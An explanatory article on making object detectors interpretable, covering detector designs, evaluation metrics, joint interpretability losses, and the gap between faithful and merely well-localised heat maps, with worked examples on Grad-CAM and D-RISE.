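# Training object detectors to explain their detections: joint interpretability objectives compared with post-hoc explanation

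## How object detectors work and where an explanation can come from

An object detector finds the objects in an image and names each one. It returns a list of detections, each with three parts: a bounding box (an upright rectangle around the object), a class label such as "car" or "seal", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Driver-assistance systems use detectors to find pedestrians, and ecologists use them to count animals in drone footage.

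A detector is a neural network with millions of learned weights, and its list of detections doesn't show whether it recognised a seal by the shape of the animal or by the ice the animal was lying on. High accuracy doesn't show this either. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, describe a network that predicted from photographs of faces whether the person wore lipstick. Masking the mouth, or pasting in a different one, barely changed its score, because the network had learned to rely on other features, such as the eyes, that tended to accompany lipstick in the training photographs.

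Engineers can compute explanations from a finished detector, or they can build and train the detector to produce them. Following one image through a detector helps show how the two approaches differ.

### From pixels to boxes

The image enters the detector as a grid of pixels. The backbone, the first and largest part of the detector, turns it into a feature map, which is a much coarser grid with a long vector of numbers at each position. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced a detector whose feature map is 32 times smaller than the image in each direction. A 640 by 480 pixel image becomes a 20 by 15 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position.

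Those numbers have no predefined meanings. Training determines what each one responds to, which is often a mixture of things. Zhang and Zhu, for example, describe a single filter (a learned pattern detector inside the network) that responds to both the head and the tail of an animal. Each position on the map also draws on far more of the image than the patch beneath it. Ren, He and colleagues (2015), in *Faster R-CNN*, report that the window feeding one position of their proposal network is 171 or 228 pixels across, depending on the backbone, in images whose shorter side is 600 pixels. So a method that picks out a position on the feature map and colours the patch beneath it assumes that the response came from that patch.

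The backbone is followed by a set of smaller layers, called the head, that turn feature vectors into class scores and box coordinates. In many detectors, two parallel layers take the same features, and one produces the scores while the other produces the coordinates. The coordinates are often corrections to a starting box. For a starting box with horizontal centre x_a and width w_a, and a predicted box with centre x and width w, the network of Ren and colleagues predicts (x − x_a)/w_a for the horizontal shift and log(w/w_a) for the change in width. It does the same for the vertical position and height.

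### Overlap, duplicates and accuracy

To compare two boxes, researchers use intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU(A, B) = area of A ∩ B / area of A ∪ B

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes, and even a modest shift lowers it considerably. If two 100-by-100-pixel squares start in the same position and one moves sideways by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels out of a combined 12,000, an IoU of 0.67. If it moves by 50 pixels instead, the IoU drops to 0.33.

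Most detectors find the same object many times because neighbouring locations on the feature map all respond to it. Non-maximum suppression is usually used to remove the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set IoU, and repeats with the next highest-scoring box that remains. This makes detections harder to explain, because a slight change to the image can remove a box from the output even when the evidence for that box is unchanged, if an overlapping box now scores slightly higher.

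The standard measure of accuracy, mean average precision (mAP), also depends on IoU. For each class, the evaluation ranks all detections in the test images by confidence. A detection counts as correct if its IoU with a real object of that class exceeds a threshold and no higher-ranked detection has already been matched to that object. As more of the ranked list is included, recall (the share of real objects found so far) rises while precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) tends to fall. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over all classes.

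A detector's score depends heavily on the IoU threshold. The older PASCAL VOC benchmark uses 0.5. COCO, the benchmark most papers now report, averages scores over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, and *WildFin* (2026), a benchmark of fish filmed in the wild, does the same. With the same weights and images, Carion and colleagues' detector scores 42.0 on COCO by the averaged measure and 62.4 at 0.5 alone.

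Detectors have also become more accurate. In the same tests, a standard Faster R-CNN scored 40.2 on COCO, averaged over thresholds. On that measure, *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports 40.9 to 57.5 across its five model sizes, and *GTR* (2026) reports 53.6 to 59.4 for its models. *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) reports a score above 60 for a detector that still runs in real time. An interpretability method tested on a detector from 2015 or 2020 was therefore tested on a much less accurate model than those available today.

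### Three designs

**Two-stage detectors** first find regions that might contain an object of any kind, then classify the object. In Faster R-CNN, the first stage slides a small window over the feature map. At each position, it predicts whether each of nine reference boxes, or anchors (three sizes in three shapes), contains an object and how to shift the box to fit it. A 1000 by 600 pixel image yields about 20,000 anchors. Non-maximum suppression at an IoU of 0.7 leaves about 2,000 region proposals, and at test time the detector can use only the top 300.

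The proposals vary in size, but the layers that follow need an input of fixed size. Region pooling therefore divides each proposal's patch of the feature map into sections and extracts a block of features of that fixed size, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. The second stage computes the class scores and a refined box from that block. Because each candidate object has its own block of features, a designer has an obvious place to look for the object's parts.

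**One-stage detectors** skip the proposals and predict classes and boxes directly across the image. The first YOLO, introduced in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell predicts two boxes and one set of class probabilities, for 98 boxes in all. Non-maximum suppression then adds 2 to 3 points of mAP on PASCAL VOC. Every prediction draws on the entire image, so the evidence for a detection may lie well outside its box. Redmon and colleagues credit this use of the entire image for YOLO mistaking less than half as many background patches for objects as Fast R-CNN, the two-stage predecessor of Faster R-CNN.

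*FCOS* (2019) detects objects without anchors. At each location on the feature map, it predicts 80 class scores, one for each COCO class, and the distances to the four sides of the box. It also predicts a "centre-ness" value that decreases towards the edge of the object. The final boxes are ranked by class score multiplied by centre-ness, so an explanation of a box's score has to account for both. YOLO's confidence is similarly the class probability multiplied by the expected IoU of the box with the real object.

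**Detection transformers** descend from DETR, the detector of Carion and colleagues. An encoder first lets every place on the feature map exchange information with every other. A decoder then works with a fixed set of learned vectors, the object queries, 100 of them in the original. Each query gathers what it needs from the map by cross-attention:

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), H = AV

Here Q holds the queries, K and V hold two learned transformations of the features at each location, and d is the length of the vectors. Row i of A holds a positive weight for each location in the image, and these weights sum to 1. Row i of H is the average of the features using those weights, and the later layers turn it into either one box and one class or "no object". COCO images contain seven objects on average, so most queries must usually return "no object".

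During training, an algorithm pairs each real object with exactly one query, choosing the pairing with the lowest total class and box error. Training penalizes a second query that reports the same object, so the model learns to report each object once and does not need non-maximum suppression. When Carion and colleagues applied it to the output of the last layers, accuracy fell slightly because it deleted correct boxes.

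A row of A can be plotted as a heat map for one object. Carion and colleagues plotted these rows and found the weight mostly on extremities such as heads and legs. However, the encoder has already mixed information across the whole image by the time the decoder reads the features, so a large weight at the position of a hoof does not necessarily mean that the detector relies on the hoof's pixels.

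The designs are less distinct than they once were. Robinson and colleagues can remove the entire decoder from their transformer after training, leaving what is in effect a one-stage detector. YOLO26 has one head that produces 8,400 candidates and needs non-maximum suppression, and another that returns at most 300 detections and doesn't need it. Design still affects which explanation methods can be used. The survey *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025) notes that some methods fit only one-stage detectors and others only two-stage detectors.

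### Why a detection is harder to explain than a label

A classifier gives one answer for the whole image, so an explanation can treat the whole image as evidence for that answer. In a drone photograph of forty seals on a beach, however, asking which pixels support "seal" highlights the entire colony. A useful explanation of a detection must be instance-specific, meaning that it concerns a single seal and not its neighbours. Zhou, Johnston and Bent (2026), in *Det-LIME*, describe the problems with applying the classifier version of LIME, a popular explanation method, to such ecological images. It explains a score for the whole image, when the ecologist wants to know about one box. It hides patches so coarse that one patch can cover several small animals. It also cannot follow a particular seal across altered copies of the image as the detector's boxes move and change order.

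A detection includes a box as well as a class, and Xiang, Li and Dai (2026), in *EIVE*, treat the need to explain both as the main obstacle to borrowing methods from classification. The evidence for the class may differ from the evidence for the box. Carion and colleagues suggest that their decoder attends to an object's extremities because it needs them to extract the class and the object's boundaries. If that is right, a bright spot on a horse's hoof might mean that the detector uses the hoof to identify the horse or merely to locate its edge, and the heat map alone doesn't show which.

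Many methods avoid the problem by combining both claims into one number. For each altered image, Zhou and colleagues multiply the confidence of the matching box by 0.7 + 0.3 · IoU, where IoU is measured against the original box. They chose 0.7 and 0.3 as reasonable defaults after pilot runs. This is a sensible way to get a working tool, but the resulting map explains a mix of class and position in proportions that the designers chose.

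### Adding interpretability to the loss

Training adjusts the weights of a network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. A detector's loss is already a compromise, since it must add errors about classes to errors about boxes. Ren and colleagues weight the box term by a factor of 10 when they train their proposal network. They also tried other values: mAP on PASCAL VOC 2007, at an IoU of 0.5, was 67.2 with a factor of 0.1, 69.9 with 10 and 69.1 with 100. A joint objective extends the same idea by one more term:

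L = L_detection + λ · L_interpretability

The second term is small when the explanation has some property the designer wants, such as a compact heat map. Both terms act on the same network weights, and λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. Values of λ are hard to compare across papers because their effect depends on the scale of each term. In Faster R-CNN, for example, Ren and colleagues divide the class term by 256 and the box term by about 2,400, so multiplying the box term by 10 gives the two roughly equal weight.

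Some of what λ does follows from the formula alone. Write D for the detection loss and I for the interpretability loss, and suppose that training finds the true minimum at λ = a and again at a larger value, λ = b. Each solution is at least as good as the other at its own λ:

D_a + a·I_a ≤ D_b + a·I_b

D_b + b·I_b ≤ D_a + b·I_a

Adding the two lines gives (b − a)(I_b − I_a) ≤ 0, so the interpretability loss cannot rise as λ grows. The first line then implies that the detection loss cannot fall. On the training images, with perfect optimisation, improving interpretability therefore makes the detection loss worse unless the two aims happen to agree. On new images, the extra term can help detection, much as other constraints on a network sometimes curb overfitting. Xiang and colleagues report that their term improved both detection and the heat maps.

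Training with a loss encourages only what the loss measures. For example, if the interpretability term measures how tightly an explanation map clusters inside the bounding box, training will tend to produce tightly clustered maps, whether or not the detector relies on the regions they cover.

### Three places an explanation can come from

"Explainable detector" can therefore mean different things, and the literature often does not distinguish between them. Zhang and Zhu's survey separates studying trained networks from building explainable ones, but it groups networks with an added loss and networks with a different architecture together in the second category.

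A post-hoc explanation is computed after training and does not change the detector. Det-LIME, for example, hides patches of a photograph, reruns a trained seal detector on each altered copy, and fits a linear model to estimate how much each patch contributed to the detection.

A loss that shapes a heat map during training changes the detector's weights. For example, Xiang and colleagues train detection transformers with an added constraint on where the cross-attention falls, so that the attention weights for each object become more concentrated.

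An architecture can also compute its prediction from the explanation. The interpretable R-CNN described in Zhang and Zhu's survey divides each candidate region into parts, scores the region from the parts it chooses, and returns that division along with the bounding box.

This last arrangement may involve no interpretability loss. The ordinary detection loss can train the choice of parts, because the class score depends on it. In the formula above, λ is then zero, so anyone who searched for explainable detectors by looking for an extra loss term would miss this one. A detector can also have a large λ and a good-looking heat map while its class scores come from elsewhere in the network.

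The cases differ in whether the detector still works when its explanation is removed. The seal detector works exactly as before without Det-LIME, but the interpretable R-CNN has nothing to score without its division into parts. The detector of Xiang and colleagues falls in between. Its decoder needs the cross-attention weights, but the map shown to users fuses those weights from several layers, and the detector does not use the fused map to make predictions.

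## Localised evidence, faithful evidence and distinguishing parts

Suppose a detector recognises boats by the water around them. Boats were nearly always afloat in its training photographs, so the detection loss fell without the network learning what a hull looks like. The detector now puts a correct box around a fishing boat, and an engineer wants a heat map showing how much each part of the image mattered to that detection. A faithful map would have its highest values on the water, mostly outside the box. A map that highlighted the hull instead would look more convincing but would misrepresent what the detector relied on.

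The true map has high faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation shows what determined the detector's output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness similarly, as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. The false map has good localisation, which is the degree to which a heat map falls on the detected object. Faithfulness and localisation are easy to confuse because they coincide whenever the detector relies on the object.

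In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) report a real case much like the boat example. They compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a deep neural network and an older kind of model built on Fisher vectors, which summarise the statistics of small image patches. The network led by about 25 points of average precision on sheep, but only by 77.2 to 70.9 on boats. Although both models scored fairly well on boats, heat maps suggested that the Fisher model had not learned to recognise the boats themselves. Its heat lay on the water below them, while the network's lay on the boats. The models were almost level on horses (81.6 and 80.5), yet in one horse photograph nearly all of the Fisher model's heat fell on a copyright tag in the bottom left corner, and the average map for the class was hot in the same corner.

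Those findings rest on heat maps, which could be unfaithful. To test the maps, Bach and colleagues scrambled image regions with noise, starting with the hottest, and the Fisher model's score fell faster than when they scrambled regions in random order.

Detectors also rely on context outside the box they draw around an object. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, found that a detector used the tap above a sink to detect the sink. COCO's annotators had left taps out of the "sink" boxes, but sinks nearly always have one.

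### Typical parts and distinguishing parts

Even a faithful map that falls on the object can fail to answer a person's question about the detection. Bach and colleagues found that wheels were strong evidence for "bike" in the Fisher model. Wheels are typical of bicycles, but motorbikes have them too, so they don't explain why a detector chose "bicycle" over "motorbike".

A distinguishing part is one that raises the score of the object's class above that of the nearest rival class. To make this exact, write z_c(x) for the raw score of class c on image x, before the detector converts it to a probability, and x∖p for the same image with part p hidden. The effect of the part on class c is

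Δ_c(p) = z_c(x) − z_c(x∖p)

and its contrastive effect, against a rival class r, is

Δ_c(p) − Δ_r(p) = [z_c(x) − z_r(x)] − [z_c(x∖p) − z_r(x∖p)]

The part distinguishes c from r if this difference is positive. Suppose a detector gives a bicycle a score of 6 for "bicycle" and 4 for "motorbike". Hiding the wheels lowers both scores by 3, so the contrastive effect of the wheels is 3 − 3 = 0. Hiding the pedals lowers the "bicycle" score by 1 and raises the "motorbike" score by 0.5, so their contrastive effect is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. A faithful heat map for the bicycle score alone would put three times as much heat on the wheels as on the pedals, although only the pedals distinguish the two classes.

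In detectors that use a softmax to turn raw scores into probabilities, the ratio of two class probabilities is e raised to the difference of their raw scores. Here "bicycle" is initially e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as "motorbike". Hiding the wheels doesn't change this ratio, but hiding the pedals reduces it to e^0.5 ≈ 1.6.

Whether a part is distinguishing depends on the class the object is compared with. A bicycle's second wheel matters a great deal when the alternative is a unicycle. It also depends on the detector. Pedals distinguish bicycles from motorbikes, but they are not a distinguishing part for a detector that ignores them. Distinguishing evidence can also lie outside the object, as when water separates boats from cars.

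In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) made contrastive heat maps by giving each output of a classifier an artificial opposite, with the signs of its last-layer weights flipped. Subtracting the "non-elephant" map from the "elephant" map cancelled the evidence common to both. In a photograph of an elephant with a zebra, the ordinary elephant map partly highlighted the zebra, and the contrastive map did so much less. However, this method contrasts an elephant with everything that isn't an elephant, which is vaguer than a contrast with one named class. Petsiuk and colleagues came closer to the definition above in studying a detector that had labelled a television as a microwave. They computed a map for each label and subtracted one from the other, and the difference pointed to the television's surroundings as the cause of the mistake.

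### Measuring where the heat falls

Most evaluations of heat maps don't test for contrast. They measure where the heat lies or what happens when the hot places disappear.

The **pointing game**, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, uses only the hottest pixel of each map. If that pixel lies inside the annotated object it counts as a hit, and the score is hits / (hits + misses). The **energy-based pointing game**, from *Score-CAM* (2019), uses the whole map H and computes the share of heat that falls in the annotated box:

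energy score = Σ H inside the box / Σ H over the whole image

**Compactness** measures how tightly the heat gathers around its own peak. Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, define it for an object whose box has height h and width w, where x̂ is the hottest position, as

compactness = √( Σ H(x)·‖x − x̂‖² / [Σ H(x) · (h² + w²)/4] )

Lower values mean a more concentrated map. The formula uses the size of the box but not its position, so a map concentrated in the wrong corner of the image still scores very well.

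Zhao and Chan also propose an **object discrimination index** for crowded scenes, which measures how much heat leaks onto the neighbours:

index = heat on all the other objects / heat on all objects, target included

The index tests whether a map is instance-specific, and lower values are better. It leaves out the background, so it is poorly suited to the boat detector, because the index is undefined (zero divided by zero) when all the heat is on the water.

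All four are localisation measures. Bach and colleagues used nearly the same calculation to study the classifier rather than to score the map. They divided the average heat per pixel outside the box by the average inside, and took a high ratio to mean that the classifier used a lot of context. The ratio was high for the Fisher model on boats and aeroplanes. The same heat would have lowered the map's energy score.

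### Measuring what moves the score

Measuring faithfulness requires an experiment on the detector. In the **deletion** test, the evaluator gradually removes pixels, starting with the hottest in the map, and reruns the detector at each step to plot its confidence. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall sharply early on, so a small area under the curve is better. The **insertion** test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the hottest pixels first, so a large area is better.

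Since a detector's boxes change with every altered image, the evaluator has to decide which box to follow and what to record about it. Petsiuk and colleagues compare the original detection with every candidate on the altered image and take the highest product of box IoU, similarity of class probabilities and, if the detector has one, the score for containing any object. *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025) records the highest confidence among boxes that overlap the target with an IoU above 0.5. Xiang and colleagues draw separate curves for the class confidence and for the IoU with the annotated box. Separate curves are more informative because a map can be right about the class and wrong about the box. But measuring IoU against the annotation is reliable only if the original box was accurate. If the detector drew the box too wide because of a misleading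 edge, deleting that edge could raise the IoU, and a faithful map would score worse for highlighting it.

### The measures on a small grid

The boat from the earlier example is now on a grid of three rows and four columns. It occupies the two middle cells of the second row, and its box fits them exactly. The toy detector's confidence is the sum of the contributions from visible cells. The left half of the boat adds 0.1, the four water cells add 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and everything else adds nothing, for a total of 0.9. The first heat map is exactly proportional to these contributions, and the second is the neat but false one.

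| | Map on the water | Map on the boat |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (sky, sky, sky, sky) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Row 2 (sky, boat, boat, sky) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 5, 3, 0 |
| Row 3 (water, water, water, water) | 1, 4, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Pointing game | miss | hit |
| Energy score (higher is better) | 1/9 = 0.11 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| Compactness (lower is better) | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Confidence after one deletion (lower is better) | 0.5 | 0.8 |

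Compactness depends on the size of the box, which is one cell high and two wide, so (h² + w²)/4 = 1.25. On the boat map, 4 units of heat lie one cell from the peak, so compactness is √(4 / (9 × 1.25)) = 0.60. On the water map, 4 units lie one cell from the peak and 1 unit lies two cells away. The distances are squared, so the sum is 4 × 1² + 1 × 2² = 8 and compactness is √(8 / (9 × 1.25)) = 0.84.

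The deletion step hides each map's hottest cell. Hiding the water map's hottest cell lowers confidence from 0.9 to 0.5, while hiding the boat map's lowers it by only 0.1. After two more deletions, confidence is 0.2 for the water map and 0.4 for the boat map. Deletion therefore ranks the water map, which is the true one, above the false boat map, whereas every localisation measure in the table ranks the boat map higher.

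### What is wrong with localisation scores

Petsiuk and colleagues state that these scores assume the model uses only the object and not its context. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) adds that annotations show where a target is but never what a model relied on, so the target's location can only be a proxy for the evidence the model used.

The problem is worse with detectors, because the predicted box already shows roughly where the object is. If that box overlaps the real one with an IoU above 0.5, a "heat map" consisting of one hot pixel at the centre of the predicted box is always a hit. If the centre were outside the real box, the real box would lie wholly to one side of it and could cover at most half of the predicted box, so the IoU could not exceed 0.5. The map also gets a perfect energy score of 1 and a perfect compactness of 0 for any detector, even though it explains nothing about how the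 detector found the object.

Nobody publishes that method, but some published methods share a little of its advantage. *G-CAME* (2023) shapes its maps with a Gaussian, a smooth bump around the detection. It reports 98% on the pointing game and more than 65% of the heat inside the box, compared with 86% and 18.4% for D-RISE (Petsiuk and colleagues). Some of that lead must come from the bump and some may reflect a better account of the detector, but the two scores can't show how much each contributes.

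The annotations cause smaller problems. Large objects are easy to hit, since a random pixel has a 60% chance of landing in a box that fills 60% of the image. Boxes also contain background in their corners, and when Petsiuk and colleagues scored the same D-RISE maps against object outlines instead, the pointing score dropped from 97% to 85%. *SL-CBM* (2026) notes that very large hot regions can inflate measures of overlap with an annotated region, and divides the overlap by the area of the hot region alone. This removes that bias, but a single hot pixel anywhere on the object then gets a full score. Zhou and colleagues found that scoring all objects in an image together disadvantages methods that explain one object at a time, so they recomputed the scores on a filtered set of images.

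The literature often classes these measures as faithfulness measures anyway. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists the pointing game as a measure of "fidelity", alongside deletion and insertion. Zhao and Chan, who are otherwise careful about this distinction, include in their faithfulness results a score for how much the heat map overlaps the object's annotated outline. In the boat example, the false map would get the highest score. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) separates the two kinds of measure. Because a "faithfulness" score in a results table could be either kind, it helps to check which one was used.

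### What is wrong with deletion and insertion

The deletion test runs the detector on images with regions removed. Its training data contained no such images, so a drop in confidence may come from the loss of evidence or just from the strangeness of the image. *EvalAttAI* (2023) and *Poly-CAM* (2022) both raise this objection. The removed region can even provide evidence itself, because a boat-shaped region filled with flat grey still has the outline of a boat.

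Insertion scores depend a good deal on what replaces the hidden pixels. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) scored maps for an ImageNet classifier by insertion, once against a blurred background and once against grey. Switching from blur to grey lowered the score from 0.79 to 0.67 for maps learned with a penalty for roughness, and raised it from 0.85 to 0.92 for maps learned without the penalty. The gap between them grew from 0.06 to 0.25 because of a choice that has nothing to do with either map.

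Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- **Blurring** instead of blanking keeps the altered image closer to a natural one. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) replaces 1.8% of the pixels at each step with a heavily blurred copy. Blur removes fine detail, however, and blurred water is still blue and still at the bottom of the picture, so this version of the test could miss the boat detector's cue.
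- **Fine-tuning** the model, the approach of *F-Fidelity* (2024), makes masked images less foreign to it. The price is that the test now runs on slightly different weights from those the explanation was about.
- **A random baseline** shows how much of the drop any deletion would cause. *EvalAttAI* runs the test with pure noise in place of a heat map and counts only the difference.

Saturation is a separate problem. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026), a study of networks that detect faked images, found that the better networks gave scores so close to 1.0 that deletion curves could show little. Its first deletion analysis ranked the networks in the opposite order to every other measure. The study switched to a rank-based measure, which divides the image into an 8 by 8 grid, hides each patch on its own, and correlates the order of the 64 heat values with the order of the 64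 score changes. This measure doesn't depend on the level of the score, but it can't help with redundant evidence. If either of two wheels is enough for "bicycle", hiding one at a time doesn't change the score, so both wheels appear irrelevant. When a score is truly saturated, the 64 changes may also be so small that their order is mostly noise.

Two related measures, average drop and average increase, have held up less well. Both mask the image with the heat map. Average drop then measures how far the class probability falls, and average increase measures how often it rises. A map that is hot almost everywhere hides almost none of the image, so the probability hardly falls and the map scores well. *SL-CBM* notes that both measures fail to detect such deliberately uninformative maps, known as Fake-CAM, and prefers a corrected version called average gain. *SVD-Fusion CAM* stopped reporting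 both measures.

Suppose all of this were fixed. Measures of faithfulness could still disagree, because there is more than one thing to measure. Shanklin and colleagues examine two that are close relatives of insertion and deletion. For a selected set of evidence R, with s the score of the predicted class,

sufficiency = s(full image) − s(only R visible), lower is better

comprehensiveness = s(full image) − s(everything except R visible), higher is better

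Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can provably rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency is the drop in a detector's score when only the part of the image picked out by the explanation is visible, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when only that part is hidden, so higher is better. For example, a detector gives a sailing boat a score of 0.9, and one explanation picks out the hull while the other picks out the sail. The score is 0.6 with only the hull visible and 0.2 with only the sail visible, so the hull is better on sufficiency (0.3 against 0.7). But the score is 0.8 with only the hull hidden and 0.6 with only the sail hidden, so the sail is better on comprehensiveness (0.3 against 0.1), because the rest of the picture can make up for a missing hull better than for a missing sail.

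Neither ranking is a measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" does not specify what an explanation claims, and that whoever picks a measure has to justify it by its intended use. That seems right for detectors. An engineer who worries that a pedestrian detector will fail when a parked car hides people's legs needs to know what happens when evidence is missing, which deletion tests. One who worries that posters will cause false alarms needs to know what evidence is enough to trigger a detection, which insertion tests.

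Deletion and insertion also favour explanation methods that work in a similar way to the tests. *Believe The HiPe* (2021) reports that its method, which makes heat maps by hiding parts of the image, outperformed its rivals on insertion, and describes this as expected because the test disturbs the input in a comparable way. The same holds for D-RISE, which weights its random masks by the same similarity score that Petsiuk and colleagues then use in the test.

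Scores from different papers aren't comparable either, so only comparisons within one table mean much. D-RISE has a deletion score of 0.044 in the paper that introduced it and 73.35, on a percentage scale, in Zhao and Chan's. The detectors differ (YOLOv3 and FCOS), as does the quantity on the curve. In their 2025 survey, Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad describe research on explaining detectors as scarce compared with work on classifiers. Researchers have begun to test the measures themselves. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses satellite and aerial images to check whether a measure keeps its ranking of explanation methods under perturbation. The 2025 and 2026 papers on detectors also add measures that classifiers don't need, such as the separate curves for class and box. *PhaseWin* adds a score for failures, the share of missed or mislabelled objects for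 which the heat map can guide the detector to a correct detection.

### Scores for sets of parts

Some models explain their predictions with prototypes, learned vectors that each stand for a typical part, such as a bird's wing. Each explanation is a set of small heat maps, one per prototype. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) propose two scores for this set in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*.

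The **distinctiveness score** starts by drawing a box of fixed size around the hottest point of each of the K prototypes of the correct class. It then averages the IoU over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs of boxes and over all test images, and subtracts the result from 1. With three prototypes, two of which overlap with an IoU of 0.33 while the third stands apart, the average is 0.11 and the score 0.89. The **comprehensiveness score** keeps the part of each map above a threshold, merges these regions, and computes the IoU of the merged region with the outline of the object. (It shares only its name with the comprehensiveness of Shanklin and colleagues, which measures a drop in score.)

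"Distinctiveness" here measures whether the prototypes differ from one another, not whether they distinguish the class from its rivals. Four prototypes on a bicycle's front wheel, rear wheel, saddle and frame would score very well, even though the two on the wheels would be useless for telling it from a motorbike. Zhu and colleagues note that prototypes scattered over the background don't overlap either. In their tests on bird photographs, an earlier model called ProtoPool reached a distinctiveness of nearly 90% while some of its prototypes activated on the background. They added the comprehensiveness score to catch this, but it is a localisation measure and shares the weakness of all the others. Neither score involves hiding a part to see whether the prediction changes. Testing whether a prototype distinguishes the class would require hiding its region and computing the contrastive effect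 against the nearest rival.

### Tests with a known answer

One way to deal with the missing ground truth is to create it. Petsiuk and colleagues trained a YOLOv3 detector on COCO images in which they had placed a coloured dot at a top corner of every box around a fire hydrant or a stop sign. On unmarked images, the detector's average precision for the two classes fell by 11% and 13% in relative terms, while the other classes were unaffected. A dot placed in empty background, far from any hydrant, could make the detector report a hydrant there, and a dot placed inside the box made the predicted box narrower. The heat map for the false hydrant correctly highlighted the dot.

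They also ran a check that takes less compute, which replaces the detector's learned weights with random ones. If a heat map stays the same, it can't have depended on what the detector learned. Their heat map turned into noise, so it passed. But the single hot pixel at the centre of the predicted box would pass too, because a detector with random weights predicts different boxes and the pixel would move with them.

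The planted dot is the stronger test because moving it establishes, without any heat map, that it influences the detector. But the correct heat map is still only partly known. The detector loses just 11% of its average precision without the dot, so it must also have learned a good deal about hydrants, and the experiment doesn't show how a faithful map should divide its heat between the dot and the hydrant. The dot is also much easier to find than a stretch of water, because it is small, sharp and always in the same place.

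## Explaining a detector after it has been trained

An engineer can study a trained detector from outside, by altering the image and watching how the detections change, or from inside, by tracing a score back through the layers that produced it. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad divide the methods into four groups: perturbation-based methods, which work from outside; gradient-based and backpropagation-based methods, which work from inside; and methods that use graphs. Several of the best-known methods were first used to explain image classifiers, and the hard part of adapting them to detectors was making each explanation specific to one detected object.

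### Why Grad-CAM highlights every person

Grad-CAM is a popular gradient method for classifiers. A gradient here is the rate at which a score changes when one number in the feature map changes. Write A_ijk for the value of channel k at position (i, j) of the feature map, n for the number of positions, and Y for the score to be explained. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients over the whole map and uses the average as the channel's weight:

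w_k = (1/n) Σ_ij ∂Y/∂A_ijk

H_ij = ReLU(Σ_k w_k · A_ijk)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Zhao and Chan trace the averaging to the assumption that a classifier's score is a weighted sum of each channel's total over the image. Position can be ignored if only the totals matter, but the score of a detected box depends heavily on position.

Suppose the feature map has four positions in a row and a single channel, which responds to people. Two people stand at the second and fourth positions, so the channel's values are 0, 5, 0, 5. The detector has drawn a box around the person at the second position, and the box's score depends only on that position, where the gradient is 0.8. The average gradient over the four positions is 0.8/4 = 0.2, and multiplying the channel by 0.2 gives a heat map of 0, 1, 0, 1. The heat map gives both people the same value, although the person at the fourth position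 had no effect on the score. Adding channels doesn't help, because each weight scales a whole channel, and a channel that responds to people responds to all of them.

Petsiuk and colleagues describe an extreme case in YOLOv3, where Grad-CAM just displays a whole channel of the map that holds the predictions. That channel covers many detections, so the heat map highlights every object of a similar class. In Zhao and Chan's tests with FCOS on COCO, the hottest pixel of a Grad-CAM map was in the right object's box only 26.7% of the time. Of the heat that fell on objects, 77% was in the boxes of the wrong ones.

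### D-RISE: hiding random parts of the image

Petsiuk and colleagues avoided gradients altogether. Their method, D-RISE, extends to detectors the random masking that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced for classifiers. It has four steps:

1. Draw a 16 by 16 grid and make each cell visible with probability 0.5. Enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, and crop it at a random offset. Repeat this to get N masks, typically 5,000.
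2. Multiply the image by each mask and run the detector on the result, keeping all of its candidate boxes.
3. For each masked image, find the candidate most similar to the original detection. Its similarity becomes the weight w_i of that mask.
4. Multiply each mask by its weight and add them up: H = Σ_i w_i · M_i.

The similarity between the original detection t and a candidate j is the same product that Petsiuk and colleagues use in their deletion test:

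s(t, j) = IoU(L_t, L_j) · (P_t · P_j)/(‖P_t‖ ‖P_j‖) · O_j

L is the box, P is the list of class probabilities, and O is the score for whether the box contains any object. Because the terms are multiplied, a candidate scores well only if its location and class are both right.

The weighted sum also gives heat to pixels that play no part in the detection. At any pixel, H is roughly N/2 times the average weight of the masks that leave that pixel visible. If the weights average 0.30 over all masks, a patch of irrelevant sky also gets an average of 0.30, while a person's head might get 0.36, only 1.2 times as much. Such a map can peak in the right place and still have most of its heat outside the box, because most of the image is outside the box. Subtracting the map's lowest value removes much of this baseline, but not the random speckle on top of it. Finer masks make the speckle worse unless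 the number of masks also rises.

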